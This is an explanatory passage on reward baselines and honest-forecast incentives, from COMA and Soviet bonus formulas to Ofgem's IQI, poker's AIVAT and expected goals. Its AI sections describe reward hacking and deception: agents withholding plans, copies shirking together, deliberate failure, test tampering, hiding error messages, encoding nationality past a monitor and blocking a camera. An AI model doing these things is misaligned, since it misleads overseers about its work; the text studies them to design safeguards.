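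Suppose agent A can repair a fault properly or add a workaround, and agent B can test the program or skip the tests. Each agent picks either option half the time. The team's rewards are:

| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A repairs the fault | 10 | 4 |
| A adds a workaround | 6 | 0 |

The average is 5. If A repairs the fault and B skips the tests, the team earns 4. With the average as a shared baseline, both agents get −1, so A is penalized even though it repaired the fault.

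COMA calculates a separate baseline for each agent. Since B skipped the tests, A could have earned the team 4 or 0, an average of 2, so A's advantage is 4 − 2 = 2. Since A repaired the fault, B could have earned the team 10 or 4, an average of 7, so B's advantage is 4 − 7 = −3. With the shared baseline, A's advantage for repairing the fault would also average 2 over many attempts, but in each attempt it would be either −1 or 5, depending on B's choice. That choice is a shock to A's advantage with a variance of 9, which the counterfactual baseline removes.

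In general, the advantage of agent $i$ is

$$A_i=Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})-\sum_{a'}\pi_i(a'\mid h_i)\,Q(s,a',a_{-i})$$

Here $Q$ is the critic's estimate, $s$ is the situation, $h_i$ is what the agent has observed and $\pi_i(a'\mid h_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a'$. The sum doesn't depend on the action the agent took, so by the earlier proof the baseline leaves the average direction of learning unchanged.

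Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, in which a separate agent with a limited view controlled each unit. The table shows the average share of battles won after training. The hand-written rule sends every unit forward to attack one enemy at a time.

| Units on each side | COMA | Same kind of critic, shared baseline | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Hand-written rule |
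|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87% | 83% | 56% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 81% | 71% | 63% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 82% | 76% | 57% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47% | 39% | 27% | 63% |

The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points, although the 4-point difference is within the margin of error. In the last battle, COMA did worse on average than the simple rule.

### Teams of language models

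Language models write long messages, so a critic cannot evaluate every alternative message. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead compares the team's result with the result when one agent is absent. If a team answers 70% of questions correctly and would answer 60% correctly without its adviser, the adviser's average credit is 0.1. The agent that writes the final answer gets a different reward, because without it there would be no answer to compare.

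*The Trace Is the State* (2026) objects that deleting an agent also changes what later agents read. If they normally receive a plan and now receive nothing, they may fail because the missing plan confuses them, which gives the planner too much credit. This error is the same for every message the planner could have sent at that point, so it doesn't affect which message looks best, but it does distort comparisons between agents.

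A more precise method would replace one message at a time and run the rest of the task again. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, includes only one method that estimates the counterfactual value of individual messages, and notes that the computation it needs grows with the number of messages and the length of the task. For a single attempt with 200 messages, five reruns per message would add up to 1,000 reruns.

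An agent can also raise its reward by making itself indispensable. Suppose a planner shares its plan, the team earns 10, and the others would still earn 8 if the planner dropped out halfway. The planner's difference reward is 10 − 8 = 2. If it keeps the plan to itself, the team earns only 9 but would earn nothing without the planner, so the planner's reward rises to 9. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* guards against this within a single attempt by requiring a comparison that doesn't depend on what the removed agent did in that attempt.

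### Copies of one model

AI developers can cheaply fill a comparison group with copies of one model, but copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a company compares its agent with $n$ copies of another model, and the copies' individual errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance in the earlier example then becomes

$$1+\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

With ten copies and a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.82 instead of 1.1. Even a thousand copies would only reduce it to 1.80, because they repeat one another's errors instead of averaging them out.

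If the agent is one of the copies, subtracting the baseline removes the effect of their shared mistakes, as if those mistakes were bad luck. Every residual reward is then zero, as in a GRPO group whose answers are all wrong.

Copies might also hold back together without an agreement. In the earlier example, an agent gained 5 by working while the others did nothing. But an agent that knows the others are copies of itself in the same situation may expect them to do whatever it does. It then sees only two outcomes: everyone works and it loses 5, or nobody works and it loses nothing. Ordinary training doesn't teach this, because an algorithm such as GRPO treats the group's average as a fixed number. The danger comes from agents that understand how the company calculates their reward and plan accordingly.

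Isolating the copies from one another wouldn't prevent this, because they don't need to communicate. A safer comparison is an older model that no longer learns, run separately on a sample of the same faults. Unusually hard faults lower its results too, so the baseline still adjusts for difficulty. The current agents can't bargain with the older model, and they can't harm it if they have no access to its computer. If they all start to do less, their results fall relative to the older model's, which a comparison among themselves wouldn't show. The company has to pay for some repairs twice, and it needs to keep secret which faults are in the sample so that the agents don't save their effort for those.

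## Baselines the agent announces in advance

An agent usually knows more about its own prospects than the people who pay it, so a company could ask it to forecast its result and use the forecast as the baseline. But if the company simply pays for results above the forecast, the agent gains by forecasting low. A factory that can make 100 tons is paid for none of them if it forecasts 100, for 40 if it forecasts 60, and for all 100 if it forecasts zero.

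Managers also forecast low when they negotiate budgets. In an example from Jensen (2003), a company's unit heads look for a forecast that won't infuriate the chief executive but that they will very probably meet. Their forecasts add up to much less than the company's overall target, and they spend the next month explaining why they can't do better.

The company often needs forecasts, so it can't always stop asking for them. Weitzman points out in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) that planners have to know roughly who will produce what, because too few parts can be a disaster for the factories that use them and surplus parts are practically worthless.

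### The Soviet bonus formula

Weitzman analyzed a three-stage bonus scheme that the Soviet Union began to introduce in 1971 to make factories announce ambitious targets.

1. The planners set a tentative target $\bar y$, a tentative bonus $\bar B$ for meeting it, and three rates of pay, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. (Here $\gamma$ is not a discount factor.)
2. The factory announces its own target $\hat y$. The planned bonus rises by $\beta$ for each unit above the tentative target and falls by $\beta$ for each unit below it.
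3. The factory produces $y$. It gains $\alpha$ for each unit above its announced target and loses $\gamma$ for each unit below.

The final bonus is therefore

$$B=\bar B+\beta(\hat y-\bar y)+\begin{cases}\alpha(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y\ge\hat y\\ -\gamma(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y<\hat y\end{cases}$$

The scheme works only if $0<\alpha<\beta<\gamma$. The Soviet rules required $\alpha$ to be at least 30% below $\beta$, and $\gamma$ at least 30% above it. Suppose the rates are 0.7, 1 and 1.3, the tentative target is 80, and the factory knows it can make exactly 100. Leaving out the tentative bonus, its choices are:

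| Announced target | Change in the planned bonus | Adjustment after production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | +14 | 14 |
| 100 | +20 | 0 | 20 |
| 120 | +40 | −26 | 14 |

The factory earns 1 for each unit it promises and delivers, and 0.7 for each unit it delivers without promising. For each unit it promises but fails to deliver, it earns 1 and then loses 1.3.

Most factories can't predict their output exactly. Suppose a factory considers raising its target by one small unit, and let $P$ be its chance of meeting the target. The planned bonus rises by $\beta$. If the factory meets the target, it gives up the $\alpha$ it would have earned for exceeding the lower one, so it gains $\beta-\alpha$. If it falls short, it pays $\gamma$ and so loses $\gamma-\beta$. It should keep raising the target until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

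$$P(\beta-\alpha)=(1-P)(\gamma-\beta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P=\frac{\gamma-\beta}{\gamma-\alpha}$$

With the rates above, $P$ is 0.3/0.6, or one half, so the factory announces its median forecast. If output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120, the factory announces 100. If the planners raise $\gamma$ to 1.9, $P$ becomes 0.75 and the factory announces 90, a target it will meet three times out of four.

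Weitzman recommends that planners set the rate $\beta$ to reflect the value to them of a promised unit, $\alpha$ the value of an unexpected one, and $\gamma$ the loss from an unexpected shortage. For raw materials, $\gamma$ should probably be high, because a shortage disrupts many other factories. He saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analyzed how to set the rates.

### A scoring rule for forecasts

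Under a *proper scoring rule*, as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) explains, a forecaster cannot expect a higher score by reporting anything other than what it believes. Under a *strictly* proper rule, every other report has a lower expected score. Rearranging the Soviet formula shows that it contains such a rule:

$$B=\bar B+\beta(y-\bar y)-\begin{cases}(\beta-\alpha)(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y\ge\hat y\\ (\gamma-\beta)(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y<\hat y\end{cases}$$

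The last term penalizes forecasting errors. Statisticians use the same penalty to score forecasts of a *quantile*, the value that the result will fall below with a given probability. The median is the quantile for a probability of one half.

The rearranged formula also shows that the baseline is the planners' tentative target, $\bar y$, and that the factory's forecast affects only the penalty. If the factory persuades the planners to lower the tentative target from 80 to 70, it earns 10 more, even if it honestly announces 100. The scheme therefore makes the announcement truthful but still rewards the factory for manipulating the tentative target.

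Weitzman's advice about the rates is an example of a general method. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that one can turn any decision problem into a proper scoring rule. The payer asks for the agent's belief, works out which decision would be best if that belief were correct, and pays the agent what that decision turns out to be worth. The agent cannot expect to earn more by lying, because a false report can only lead to a decision that the agent considers no better.

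In 1985 Kent Osband and Stefan Reichelstein generalized such schemes to other features of a forecast, such as its average. To obtain an honest average, the payer can choose a function $\varphi$ that curves upward and pay

$$\varphi(\hat y)+\varphi'(\hat y)\,(y-\hat y)$$

Each forecast gives the agent a different straight line relating its pay to its result. The line touches the curve $\varphi$ at the forecast and lies below it everywhere else, so the agent earns the most on average by forecasting the result it expects. For example, let $\varphi(\hat y)=\hat y^2/200$ and suppose the agent expects a result of 100. It earns 50 on average if it announces 100, and 48 if it announces 80 or 120. Announcing 80 also weakens its incentive to work, because it then earns only 0.8 for each extra unit instead of 1.

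### Sales forecasts at IBM

In 1978 Jacob Gonik described a bonus scheme of this kind for IBM's sales staff in Brazil. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* calls it perhaps the best-known way to make sales staff both work hard and share what they know about the market.

IBM gave each salesperson a quota, and they then forecast their own sales. Someone who sold exactly the quota earned 120 points if they had forecast that amount, but 90 if they had forecast half the quota or one and a half times the quota. This is the Soviet formula with rates of 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 points for each percent of the quota. The best forecast is again the median, and the salesperson still gains if the company sets a lower quota.

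Companies have also tried simpler versions. Selling Power (2020) describes an American car company that offered its sales staff a choice of three goals, each with its own reward. A salesperson who chooses a harder goal shows confidence. But the company paid no reward to anyone who missed their goal and nothing extra for exceeding it, so someone who had reached the goal, or could no longer reach it, had no reason to sell another car. The goals were also based on each person's past sales, which brings back the ratchet effect.

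### Britain's energy networks

The British energy regulator, Ofgem, used a more elaborate scheme from 2005 to 2021. Ofgem limits what the owners of local electricity and gas networks can charge by setting an allowance for each company's spending over several years. A company keeps part of anything it doesn't spend, so it gains by exaggerating its forecast costs. Ofgem introduced the *Information Quality Incentive* (IQI) to remove this gain.

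The Competition and Markets Authority, which hears appeals against Ofgem's decisions, explains the scheme in its 2015 ruling *British Gas Trading Limited*. Ofgem compared each company's forecast with its own estimate of efficient costs. A company with a higher forecast received a somewhat higher allowance, but it kept a smaller share of any savings and received a smaller upfront payment or larger penalty.

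Suppose Ofgem estimates a company's costs at £100 million, and the company privately expects to spend exactly that. If it forecasts £120 million, its allowance is 75% of Ofgem's figure plus 25% of its own, or £105 million. It spends £5 million less than this and keeps half of the difference, or £2.5 million. The upfront penalty of £1.8 million reduces its gain to £0.7 million. The CMA's figures for other forecasts are:

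| Forecast (£ million) | Gain from underspending | Upfront payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

The company earns the most by forecasting honestly, but exaggerating its forecast by £10 million costs it just £0.2 million. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) ("totex" means total expenditure) gives a more extreme example from the gas networks, where a company that spent £85 million after forecasting £105 million earned only £0.3 million less than if it had forecast correctly.

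Because the penalty for exaggerating is so small, even a small benefit from it can outweigh the penalty. Ofgem based its cost estimates partly on comparisons of the companies' forecasts. If a forecast of £110 million led Ofgem to raise its estimate by 1%, the company in the example would earn about £2.1 million, compared with £1.7 million for an honest forecast. The proof that an honest forecast earns the agent the most assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the payer's estimate.

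In 2018 Ofgem found that the companies' forecasts exceeded expected spending by up to 23% in some groups of companies, though it acknowledged that some of this gap could reflect real savings. In its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), Ofgem concluded that forecasts had been systematically higher than spending and that the IQI had probably been too weak. Some respondents said the IQI would have worked better if Ofgem had shared the design earlier. One company called it complex and hard to calibrate, and another thought it had still been better than nothing.

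Ofgem also changed the payments after companies had submitted their forecasts. In 2014 it lowered its own estimates of efficient costs, which would have left ten electricity networks with upfront penalties totaling about £290 million. It then relaxed the scheme, reducing the total to £3 million. British Gas, which supplies energy over these networks, appealed. The CMA accepted that some change was justified but found this one too generous, and increased the penalties by £78 million.

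Formally, the change didn't weaken the incentive to be honest, because it raised every possible payoff by the same amount, much like subtracting a fixed baseline. But the CMA noted that such unexpected changes can affect whether companies believe the regulator's promises next time.

Ofgem considered a stronger version of the IQI, which would have raised the cost of the £20 million exaggeration from £0.3 million to £2 million. It instead chose a system that relies less on companies' forecasts. Companies now keep a larger share of savings on costs that Ofgem can estimate with confidence, and a smaller share on other costs. Ofgem also rewards or penalizes companies for their business plans. According to Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024), first-round results ranged from a penalty of £64.1 million to a reward of £21.8 million. Some companies asked for the IQI back, but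 Ofgem kept the new system.

In the next round, six of eight companies received rewards, according to *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations* by the economics consultancy Oxera. Ofgem allowed 85% of the spending that companies requested, up from 84% in the previous round. Companies still request much more than Ofgem considers necessary, although this alone doesn't show that they are dishonest.

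### Caution, later targets and extra effort

Weitzman's formula assumes that the agent cares only about its average bonus. An agent that dislikes risk announces a lower target, so if the planners don't know how cautious a factory is, they can conclude only that its chance of meeting the target is at least $(\gamma-\beta)/(\gamma-\alpha)$.

Weitzman also says that the scheme only weakens the ratchet effect, because the planners intend to fix the targets and rates for five years but may raise them afterward. Ofgem's newer system had a ratchet effect even within a single round. When a company forecast costs below Ofgem's estimate, Ofgem lowered the company's allowance to match, so the company lost the difference. Ofgem has since considered letting such companies keep part of that difference.

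Agents can also change their results to fit their forecasts. Suppose a factory can produce more by working harder, at a cost to itself of 1.1 per unit. With the earlier rates, the extra work isn't worthwhile above the target, where a unit earns 0.7, but it is worthwhile below the target, where a missing unit costs 1.3. The factory will therefore make up any shortfall. Weitzman shows that it chooses its target as before, with 1.1 in place of $\gamma$:

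$$P=\frac{1.1-1}{1.1-0.7}=\frac14$$

If ordinary effort yields anywhere from 80 to 120 units, the factory announces 110. It would reach this with ordinary effort only a quarter of the time, and it works harder whenever it would otherwise fall short. The planners get more output and a more reliable target.

But the same scheme can discourage an agent from using a method with higher average output but less predictable results. Suppose one method always yields 100 units, while another yields either 80 or 130 with equal probability, an average of 105. With a tentative target of 80, the factory earns 20 from the first method but at most 17.5 from the second, so it chooses the first. That choice suits planners who need a reliable supply, but not a company that wants the highest average.

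### Forecasts that decide which action is taken

Forecasts are harder to reward when someone uses them to choose what to do. Suppose the software company asks its repair agent how likely each of two methods is to fix a fault, then uses the method with the higher forecast. It gives the agent a penalty of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast for the method used, and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This penalty, the *Brier score*, is a strictly proper scoring rule for ordinary forecasts. If the true chance of success is $q$, an honest forecast has an average penalty of $q(1-q)$, which is small when the result is nearly certain.

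The agent believes that rewriting the function would work 60% of the time and a workaround 10% of the time. If it says so, the company rewrites the function and the agent's average penalty is 0.24. If it claims that rewriting would work only 5% of the time, the company uses the workaround and the penalty falls to 0.09. Nobody discovers the lie, because nobody tries the rewrite. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives the general reason, which is that the company can test only the forecast for the action it takes.

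*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem if the company always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, as the Brier score does.

In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied how to pay an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. They showed that, to encourage honest advice, the payer has to give or sell the expert shares in the project. If the price rises with each share, the number of shares bought shows how much the expert thinks the project is worth.

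One such rule pays the agent $2py-p^2$. An agent that announces a chance of $p$ buys $2p$ shares for $p^2$ in total, and each share pays 1 if the repair succeeds. The agent's average payment is $2pq-p^2$, which is highest when $p=q$, where it equals $q^2$. The agent therefore earns 0.36 on average from rewriting and only 0.01 from the workaround, so it recommends rewriting and reports the 60% honestly. This is the tangent-line payment from before, with $\varphi(p)=p^2$. But Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such rules can elicit only the expected value of the recommended action. The payer cannot also reward the agent for accurately describing other things, such as the risk of a very bad outcome, without distorting the recommendation.

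The company could instead sometimes choose a method at random, so that it might test any forecast. Yiling Chen and Ian Kash studied such rules in 2011. To keep the agent honest, the company has to divide each score by the probability of choosing that method. If it tries an unpromising method 1% of the time, it must multiply that method's score by 100, so the agent's reward depends heavily on chance.

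*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes competition between two or more forecasters. The company takes the action with the highest forecast from any of them, and each forecaster's gain is another's loss. Suppose two forecasters know the true chances in the example, and each earns its own score minus the other's. If both claim that rewriting works 5% of the time, they both get zero. If one honestly says 60% instead, the company rewrites the function, and that forecaster gains an average of 0.30 while the other loses the same amount. Neither can benefit from steering the company toward a predictable action, because this improves both scores equally. They also cannot both gain by colluding, because one's gain is the other's loss. The company takes the best action in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone.

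### Self-fulfilling forecasts

A forecast can also change the chance that the action it describes will succeed. Suppose the company gives more computing time to repairs with higher forecasts, so that a repair with an announced chance of $p$ succeeds with probability $0.3+0.5p$. The only accurate forecast is 60%, because $0.3+0.5\times0.6=0.6$. Its average Brier penalty is 0.24, but if the agent announces 100%, the true chance rises to 80% and the penalty falls to 0.20. The agent therefore does best by claiming to be certain, even though it expects to fail one time in five.

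In 2023 Oesterheld and colleagues showed that when forecasts influence results, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes. If there are only two possible results and the forecast's influence is limited, they found scoring rules that bring this report as close to the truth as desired. They proved that no rule can do this for more than two results.

The simplest protection is to keep the forecast from anyone who can affect the result until the work is finished. The company can then use the forecast to check the agent's accuracy, but not to allocate resources.

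### AI agents that predict their own success

An AI agent can state its chance of success before each task, and a developer can reward both the result and the forecast. Mehul Damani and colleagues trained language models this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), although their models stated their confidence after working out an answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty:

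$$y-(p-y)^2=2py-p^2$$

The two sides are equal because $y$ is either 0 or 1, so this is the same rule as the one with shares. The researchers report that the models' stated confidence became much more accurate without the models getting fewer answers right, while ordinary reinforcement learning made their confidence less accurate.

Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut, also in 2025, asked language models to predict their success before attempting tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. The models had no special training to forecast honestly, so the result shows only that a developer shouldn't rely on forecasts from models without that training.

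The reward for success has to be large enough to keep the agent from failing on purpose. If the reward is 0.5, an agent with a 30% chance of success averages 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06 when it forecasts honestly and does its best, but it can get 0 by announcing that it will fail and then doing so. A reward of 1 removes this gain for any chance of success. With a logarithmic score, another standard proper scoring rule, no fixed reward is enough, because the average penalty shrinks more slowly than the chance of success. The reward has to exceed 3.25 at a 10% chance and 5.6 at a 1% chance.

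Honest forecasts also don't stop an agent from picking easy tasks. Under this rule, the repair agent from the earlier examples averages $0.9^2=0.81$ on easy faults and $0.5^2=0.25$ on hard ones. The company still needs a difficulty baseline that the agent doesn't control. It could subtract what an average agent would earn with honest forecasts, which is 0.81 for an easy fault and $0.3^2=0.09$ for a hard one. The repair agent would then average 0 on easy faults and 0.16 on hard ones.

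Some of the difficulties with factories and energy companies matter less here. Standard training aims for the highest average reward, so caution shouldn't lower an agent's forecasts much. As before, there is no ratchet effect if the algorithm credits each forecast only with the reward for the same task.

Rewarding honest forecasts doesn't deter tampering with the tests. An agent that can make any test pass can announce a 100% chance of passing and earn the maximum reward of 1.

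## Scoring a decision by its expected value instead of its result

Even with an honest forecast, the agent's reward depends partly on luck because it still depends on the result. Expected-value scoring removes that luck, as in the worn disk example, but an evaluator, either a person or a trained model, must estimate each decision's expected value. Results can then be used only to improve the evaluator's later estimates. If the evaluator overrates a decision, the agent receives more reward than it should.

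### Expected goals in football

Football teams score so few goals that the result of one match is a poor guide to how well they played. Analysts therefore train a model on past shots to estimate each shot's *expected goals* (xG), the chance that it becomes a goal. The model uses features such as the distance to the goal, the angle and whether the player used a foot or the head (Davis and Robberechts, 2024, *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability*). A team's xG is the sum of its shots' xG.

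Suppose a team takes ten shots in a match, each with a 10% chance of scoring. It fails to score in 35% of such matches and scores at least twice in 26%, but its expected goals (xG) total is 1.0 every time. A coach who wants to know whether the team creates good chances learns more from the xG than from the score.

The model doesn't account for who takes the shot, so xG alone can't measure finishing skill. To measure it, analysts subtract this baseline from the player's goals, which reintroduces luck. Davis and Robberechts simulated players who convert their chances 25% more often than average, which is about how much Lionel Messi has exceeded his xG over his career. In a season of 100 shots, such a player scores 2.4 more goals than expected on average, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The chance of beating xG in at least four of five seasons is only 70%. A few lucky deflections can also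 inflate the difference. Riyad Mahrez beat his xG by 14.6 goals over five seasons, but by only 9.0 without the 17 shots that deflected off another player.

Good finishers also influence the model that evaluates them. They take many shots, and their goals raise the model's estimates for the kinds of shots they favor, which makes their finishing look less exceptional. When Davis and Robberechts added 4,000 simulated shots by players 25% better than average to the training data, Messi's surplus fell from 127.6 goals to 120.8. They then built a model that is accurate for separate groups of players and concluded from it that the standard model understates his surplus by 17%.

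### Subtracting luck in poker

In 2015, four professional poker players played 80,000 hands over seven days against the program Claudico. They won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet), which professionals consider a huge margin. Yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, because luck affects each hand so much.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) keeps the result but subtracts an estimate of the luck. After each card is dealt, an evaluator estimates how much the player can now expect to win. The method subtracts the difference between this estimate and the average estimate over all the cards that could have come.

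Suppose one card decides a hand. A quarter of the time the card is good and the player wins 32 chips. Otherwise the player loses 8. The player's true average is therefore 0.25 × 32 − 0.75 × 8 = 2 chips per hand. The table shows the corrected results with evaluators of different quality.

| Evaluator's estimates (good card, other card) | Corrected result, good card | Corrected result, other card | Average | Standard deviation |
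|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 32 | −8 | 2 | 17.3 |
| 32 and −8 (correct) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 and −8 (good card underrated) | 17 | −3 | 2 | 8.7 |
| 92 and −8 (good card overrated) | −43 | 17 | 2 | 26.0 |

In the third row, the average estimate is 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 8 = −3. The estimate after a good card is 15 above this, so the method subtracts 15 from the 32 chips. The estimate after any other card is 5 below it, so the method adds 5 to the −8.

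The average is 2 with every evaluator. To see why, let $v$ be the chips won, $p_t(a)$ the probability of card $a$ at point $t$, $u_t(a)$ the evaluator's estimate after that card, and $a_t$ the card that actually came. The corrected result is

$$v+\sum_t\Big(\sum_a p_t(a)\,u_t(a)-u_t(a_t)\Big)$$

Each card $a$ is dealt with probability $p_t(a)$, so the average of $u_t(a_t)$ equals the sum in front of it, and the bracket averages zero for any fixed estimates. A poor evaluator therefore can't bias the score toward either player, although a very poor one can add more noise than it removes.

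AIVAT extends this in two ways. Good poker players randomize their actions, so when the probability of each action is known, AIVAT treats the player's choice as another source of luck. It also averages over the private cards the player could have held. Both steps require knowing at least one player's strategy, which researchers have for their own programs but not for human opponents.

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The standard deviation fell 69%, from 25.96 chips per hand to 8.10. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so it fell by a factor of more than ten. This test used a poor evaluator, whose estimates came from a drastically simplified game that can't distinguish most card situations. In Leduc hold'em, a game small enough for nearly perfect estimates, the standard deviation fell 99.8%.

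The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals in 2019. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports a raw loss of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. The AIVAT correction changed this to a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25, so Pluribus probably played better than its opponents even though it lost money to them.

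Kim and Sandholm warn that the evaluator must be fixed before anyone sees the hands. Using the records of the Pluribus match, they adjusted the estimates afterward until all 14 players appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand. Poker players consider a win rate of 0.1 immense, and the players can't all win at once. With other adjustments, they could make any player appear to have won or lost, with overwhelming statistical significance either way. They know of no real evaluation that broke this rule.

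### Choosing what the evaluator overrates

AIVAT is hard to game because its calculation still includes the actual result and the probability of each card is known. Burch and colleagues point out that a player can't appear to do better by changing their play to suit the estimates. Expected-value scoring lacks this protection because the evaluator's estimate is the whole reward, so the agent gains by choosing actions that the evaluator overrates.

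Suppose a repair agent can choose among ten plans, each with a true value of 50 points. The evaluator's ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the top-rated plan is rated about 65 on average. An agent that always picks that plan earns about 15 extra points from the evaluator's errors. With 100 plans, the top rating averages about 75.

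Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. The ratings are still useful. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 10, the top plan of ten is rated about 72 on average but is worth about 61, so choosing it gains about 11 points over a random plan. If the size of the errors is known, the evaluator can halve every rating's distance from 50, which lowers the top rating to about 61 and makes it correct on average. But the ranking stays the same, so the agent still chooses the same plan.

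Luck in measured results averages out over many attempts, but a mistake the evaluator makes every time does not. For example, Davis and Robberechts' simulation model uses only a shot's position and the body part involved, so it would give the same xG to a shot at an open goal and to one from the same spot with three defenders in the way. A player paid by that model's xG would gain by shooting into the defenders instead of passing, match after match.

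Comparing ratings with later results can expose such mistakes. If plans rated 65 turn out to be worth 50 on average, the evaluator should lower its ratings for them. But the agent never picks underrated plans, so its choices produce no evidence about them, and the company would have to try some of them itself. A proper scoring rule can give the evaluator a reason to be accurate only if somebody eventually observes the result.

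### Deceptive inflation

An agent can also cause the evaluator to make mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when people rate an AI system after seeing only part of what it did. In the paper's main example, an agent installs software for a user and can hide error messages from the log that the user reads.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points to the user, no attempt is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because the user has to discover it later. Half of all attempts fail. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so the user rates the log at 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6.

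| Policy | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hide errors | 4.7 | 2.0 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. A more suspicious user, who thinks there is a hidden failure behind 90% of silent logs, would rate a silent log at −5.4. That is lower than the rating for a visible error, so the agent would no longer have an incentive to hide errors.

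Lang and colleagues call this behavior *deceptive inflation* and define it by comparison with a reference policy, normally the one that is truly best for the user. Let $G$ be the true value of what happened and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value the evaluator infers from what it can see. The overestimation error is

$$E^{+}=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}-G)$$

A policy inflates deceptively if both its average overestimation error and its average rating are higher than the reference policy's. In the table, hiding errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 2.7 and the average rating from 2.5 to 4.7. The definition doesn't require intent, since trial and error alone can produce the behavior.

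Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, compares it to a childhood trick in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Told to clean the house, he could sweep the dirt under the couch. He could also carry his broom through the living room so that his parents would see him working, although this took longer and got in the way of the television. Lang and colleagues call this second behavior *overjustification*. The agent corrects an underestimate of its work, but in a way that leaves the people it works for worse off. They proved that if the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not actually the best, it must show at least one of the two behaviors. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

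One possible remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator could see and would believe as a result. This led to the best policy in three of four small tests where ordinary training had failed, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth test, the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy.

### Foresight without outcomes

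Two methods for handling evaluators' mistakes were published in January 2025. One keeps later outcomes out of the reward, and the other shows them to the evaluator.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were concerned with cheating that takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to earn a false reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the early step because of the later reward, even if no person understands the connection. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) instead trains each action $a$ in situation $s$ only on

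$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. The overseer must not base its approval on what happened afterward. The progress rewards described earlier would break this rule, because they depend on how often a second model then solves the problem.

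Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

- **Writing tests and code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA it earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.
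- **Deciding on loans.** The same model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never objected. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the model scored about as well as is possible without that information.
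- **Pushing a box into a hole.** A camera ended the task as soon as it saw one box go in. An agent trained with a long enough planning horizon learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for a double reward. An agent trained with MONA did not.

Another loan experiment shows why the overseer can't look at outcomes. The researchers replaced the overseer's approval with the result a fixed copy of the model got when it decided from each summary. The model in training soon learned to hide nationality in the summary again, because this improved the copy's decisions. A forecast can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues note that if the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick.

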